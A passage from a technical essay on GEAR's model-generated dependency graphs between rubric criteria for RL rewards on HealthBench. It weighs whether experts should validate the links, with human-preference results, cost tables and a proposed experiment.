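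In the third test, people compared 250 pairs of answers, one from a policy trained with GEAR and one from a policy trained with the flat sum, without knowing which was which. Excluding ties, they chose GEAR's answer 72.9% of the time (95% confidence interval 66.7% to 78.3%). Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.72. The width of the interval implies that about 225 comparisons were not ties. Counting each tie as half a win would lower GEAR's share only to about 71%.

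This is good evidence that people can see the difference between the two policies. But the raters judged how well an answer seemed to fit the rubric, not whether an expert would consider it correct, so a fluent answer with a medical mistake could have won. The test also compared two ways of combining scores, so it doesn't show whether better links would have improved GEAR further.

### The case for checking

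A link is a judgment about what deserves credit. The link from c4 to c5 means that an answer that gives no dose may leave out a clinician's advice. Some doctors would accept that, while others would want every answer about warfarin to mention a clinician. A model can make either rule look reasonable, but someone with medical responsibility should probably choose between them.

A wrong link also persists, because a question's graph stays the same for every answer. Lv and colleagues report training for five passes through the questions, with eight answers per question in each pass, so a reversed link would distort about forty rewards in the same direction.

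Software checks, like those that Chen and colleagues run on their compiled graphs, cannot find such errors because they test only whether a graph can run. In GEAR, a program removes an average of 0.42 invalid links per HealthBench rubric, such as those that break the role rules. If the audit's average holds for HealthBench, another 0.9 false links per rubric pass this check.

Breaking loops automatically can remove the correct link. If a model makes the warning depend on the explanation and the explanation depend on the warning, at least one direction is wrong. The program has to delete a link to break the loop, but it has no independent way of determining which one an expert would keep.

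Some evidence shows how people's corrections change rubrics, but it doesn't cover graphs. *RUBAS* (2026), a study of rubric rewards for the safety of AI agents, compared human-revised rubrics with versions by three language models on 200 training examples. The human-revised rubrics were generally stricter, which the paper attributes to people correcting criteria that were too permissive or too loosely specified.

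However, the corrections were not large. Scores under GPT-5.1's rubrics differed from those under the human-revised ones by a weighted average of 0.115, compared with 0.120 across five attempts by GPT-5.1. The researchers concluded that they could use GPT-5.1's rubrics for larger-scale work.

### Graphs that people write themselves

Some developers avoid the problem by defining the graph by hand. DeepEval's *DAG (Deep Acyclic Graph)* metric is a tool for testing applications built on language models. The user writes questions for a judge and chooses whether each answer leads to another question, another metric or a fixed score from 0 to 10.

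For the first three ibuprofen criteria, the graph could begin by asking whether the answer warns of bleeding. A "no" ends with a score of 0. A "yes" leads to a question about the explanation and then to one about the warning signs:

| Warning | Explanation | Signs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not asked | Not asked | 0 |
| Yes | No | No | 5 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 7 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 8 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 10 |

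This expresses the prerequisite exactly, and the user chooses every score. But the graph doesn't add up points along the way, so each combination of results that should get its own score needs its own ending. Eleven yes-or-no criteria can require up to 2,048 endings. The method is better suited to a few strict rules that apply to many answers than to thousands of rubrics with a dozen criteria each.

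DeepEval checks the finished graph for loops, invalid connections and missing or duplicate outcomes, but people can still make mistakes that pass these checks. In one example from the documentation, a response scores 0 if it violates a refund policy and 10 if it doesn't. If the user swapped the two numbers, every violation would get full marks and the graph would still be valid. A second person therefore still needs to read a graph that was written by hand.

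Lv and colleagues also cite an older study, *Representing Scoring Rubrics as Graphs for Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2022), as an example of rubrics represented as graphs. In it, Condor, Pardos and Linn trained part of BERT, an early language model, on the text of scoring rubrics before using it to grade students' short answers. This improved the grading, especially for questions with very simple rubrics. They also tried to capture the ordered structure of the rubric text with Node2Vec, which turns the positions of points in a graph into numbers, but the effect was inconclusive. An ordered structure is different from a dependency between criteria, so this result is not evidence against graphs like GEAR's.

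### The case against

The best argument against having people validate the graphs is that GEAR raised average scores by 6.2 and 7.3 points without it, even though an 8-billion-parameter model generated the graphs and about a fifth of the audited links had some fault. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes, and a second model could review its links at little expense.

Soft discounts also limit the harm from a false link. In the first table, the false link lowers Z's reward from 0.65 to 0.52, but Z still scores higher than the other two answers. Even when Lv and colleagues placed every link at random, the policy's average score was only 0.8 points below that of the flat sum. This result makes it unlikely that a few wrong links would ruin training, although an average can hide serious failures on particular questions.

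The same experiment allows a rough estimate of how much correcting the graphs might raise scores. The average score was 65.6 with random links and 72.6 with the real graphs, in which about 80% of the audited links had the right place and type. If scores rise in proportion to the share of correct links, correcting the remaining 20% would add a little under two points. The true gain could be lower, because a model's mistakes are usually more sensible than random links, or higher, because the estimate leaves out missing links.

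Research on judges offers a partial parallel. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* reports that policies trained with Gemma 4 26B as the judge scored on average one point below those trained with the best judge tested, while grading cost about 1% as much as with the reference judges. A judge's agreement with the reference judges did not reliably predict training results. Qwen3-8B scored 0.46 on HealthBench after training with Grok 4.20 as the judge and 0.37 with GPT-oss-20B, even though GPT-oss-20B agreed more closely with the reference judges.

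By analogy, the share of valid links in a graph may not predict how well a policy trained on it will do. The analogy is limited because a judge's mistakes can vary from answer to answer, while a wrong link stays the same. Very weak judges also harmed training. The smallest policy in the study, Qwen3-1.7B, ended well below its starting score when trained with the judge LFM2 24B.

Experts may also disagree about the links. The kappa of 0.80 comes from links that a model had already proposed, and people would probably agree less if they had to find the links themselves. Disagreements about a link's direction can matter more than disagreements about its strength. If two doctors differ on whether the explanation depends strongly or weakly on the warning, X's reward is 0.23 or 0.32, and Y stays ahead in both cases. Reversing the link would put X ahead. Reviewers could therefore discuss whether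 a link exists and which way it points, and accept either strength.

Validation before training also goes out of date if the rubric changes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) reports that adding new criteria during training improved results even when people had written the original rubric. Each new criterion can depend on any of the old ones, so a graph that people approved at the start would need further checks during training.

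### What it would cost for HealthBench

In the version that Lv and colleagues used, HealthBench has 5,000 rubrics with an average of 11.48 criteria. Any criterion could depend on any other, which gives 11.48 × 10.48, or about 120, ordered pairs per rubric. The finished graphs contain an average of 10.92 links, or 54,600 in total. The hours below assume that one person needs a minute for each decision:

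| What people review | Decisions | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Every ordered pair of criteria | about 600,000 | 10,000 |
| Every pair that the role rules allow | 106,800 | 1,780 |
| Every link in the finished graphs | 54,600 | 910 |
| The most influential fifth of those links | 10,920 | 182 |
| A random sample of links | 400 | 7 |

A second reviewer would double these figures, and reading the questions and rubrics would add more. Only the first option could find every missing link, and it would take one person about five years of full-time work.

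Reviewing the finished links would take little time compared with writing the rubrics. At the PLawBench rate of three hours per question, writing 5,000 rubrics would take 15,000 hours, although that rate also includes writing the questions and reference answers. Reviewing all the links would add about 6% to that total. For new rubrics, the experts could record the dependencies while writing the criteria, when they already know why each criterion is there. Cost is a stronger objection when models write the rubrics, because human review would then be the main expense.

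To save time, reviewers could start with the links that can change the reward most. In GEAR, the largest direct effect of a link is:

effect = size of the dependent criterion's weight ÷ sum of the positive weights × (1 − retention)

For the ibuprofen rubric, this gives 0.40 for the link that activates the penalty, 0.24 for the explanation's dependence on the warning, and 0.08 for the warning signs' dependence on the warning. The formula leaves out further effects along a chain, and it relies on the model's own labels. If the model wrongly labeled the explanation's link as weak, the link's calculated effect would be 0.12, and a reviewer might never reach it. Missing links would not appear in the ranking, so reviewers should also check heavily weighted criteria that have no links.

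Reviewing a random sample takes much less work, but it corrects only the links in the sample. It is mainly useful for finding recurring mistakes. If a particular mistake affects 1% of links, a sample of 400 has a 98% chance of containing at least one case, while a sample of 60, the number that Lv and colleagues took from HealthBench, has a 45% chance. After finding such a mistake, the developer can correct the instructions to the model and rebuild every graph.

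People should check the instructions first. The HealthBench instructions include the flawed pregnancy example from earlier, in which an answer loses points for an unsafe recommendation only if it mentions that the patient is pregnant. A doctor could correct that example in a few minutes, and the correction would apply to all 5,000 graphs.

To estimate how many links are missing, experts would have to review complete rubrics. They could draw their own links for 100 randomly chosen rubrics, without seeing the model's graphs, and then compare the two sets of links. At fifteen minutes per rubric, that would take 25 hours.

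Where rubrics follow a common pattern, people can check the pattern once. The PLawBench case-analysis rubrics average four criteria, and the instructions to the graph builder list the usual ones as the conclusion, facts, legal reasoning and statutes. A lawyer could approve one set of links among these and examine only the exceptions. With APTER, Wang and colleagues save expert time similarly by having doctors review reusable criteria instead of every rubric. HealthBench rubrics vary more, so a single pattern would cover fewer of their links.

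### The experiment still to be done

No published study seems to have compared training the same policy on validated and unvalidated graphs. The closest comparisons concern the criteria rather than the links between them. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, policies trained with human-written rubrics did better than those trained with model-written ones on seven of nine measures. But people wrote those rubrics in full, which is a much larger change than correcting some links.

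*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports a gain of 8.4 percentage points on AdvancedIF, a separate instruction-following test, after training on about 1,000 examples with expert rubrics. This suggests that training on fewer questions and checking all of them is another way to reduce the work of validation. The researchers call their comparison with model-written rubrics only suggestive, because the starting models and training methods differed. Rubricon's automatically refined rubrics also improved a policy on HealthBench, so some gain is clearly possible without human review.

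A direct test would use the same criteria, judge and training budget with three versions of the graph: the model's original, one in which experts have removed or corrected faulty links, and one in which they have also added missing links. Comparing the first two would measure the benefit of correcting links, and comparing the second and third would show whether adding missing links helps more. Doctors should compare the final answers without knowing which graph was used, since faults that the rubric leaves out don't affect the rubric score.

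Such an experiment seems feasible. GEAR's average scores had a standard deviation of about 0.4 or 0.5 points across training runs, so three runs per version could probably detect a gain of two points. Detecting dangerous answers to a few questions could require a much larger test, because they would hardly change the average.
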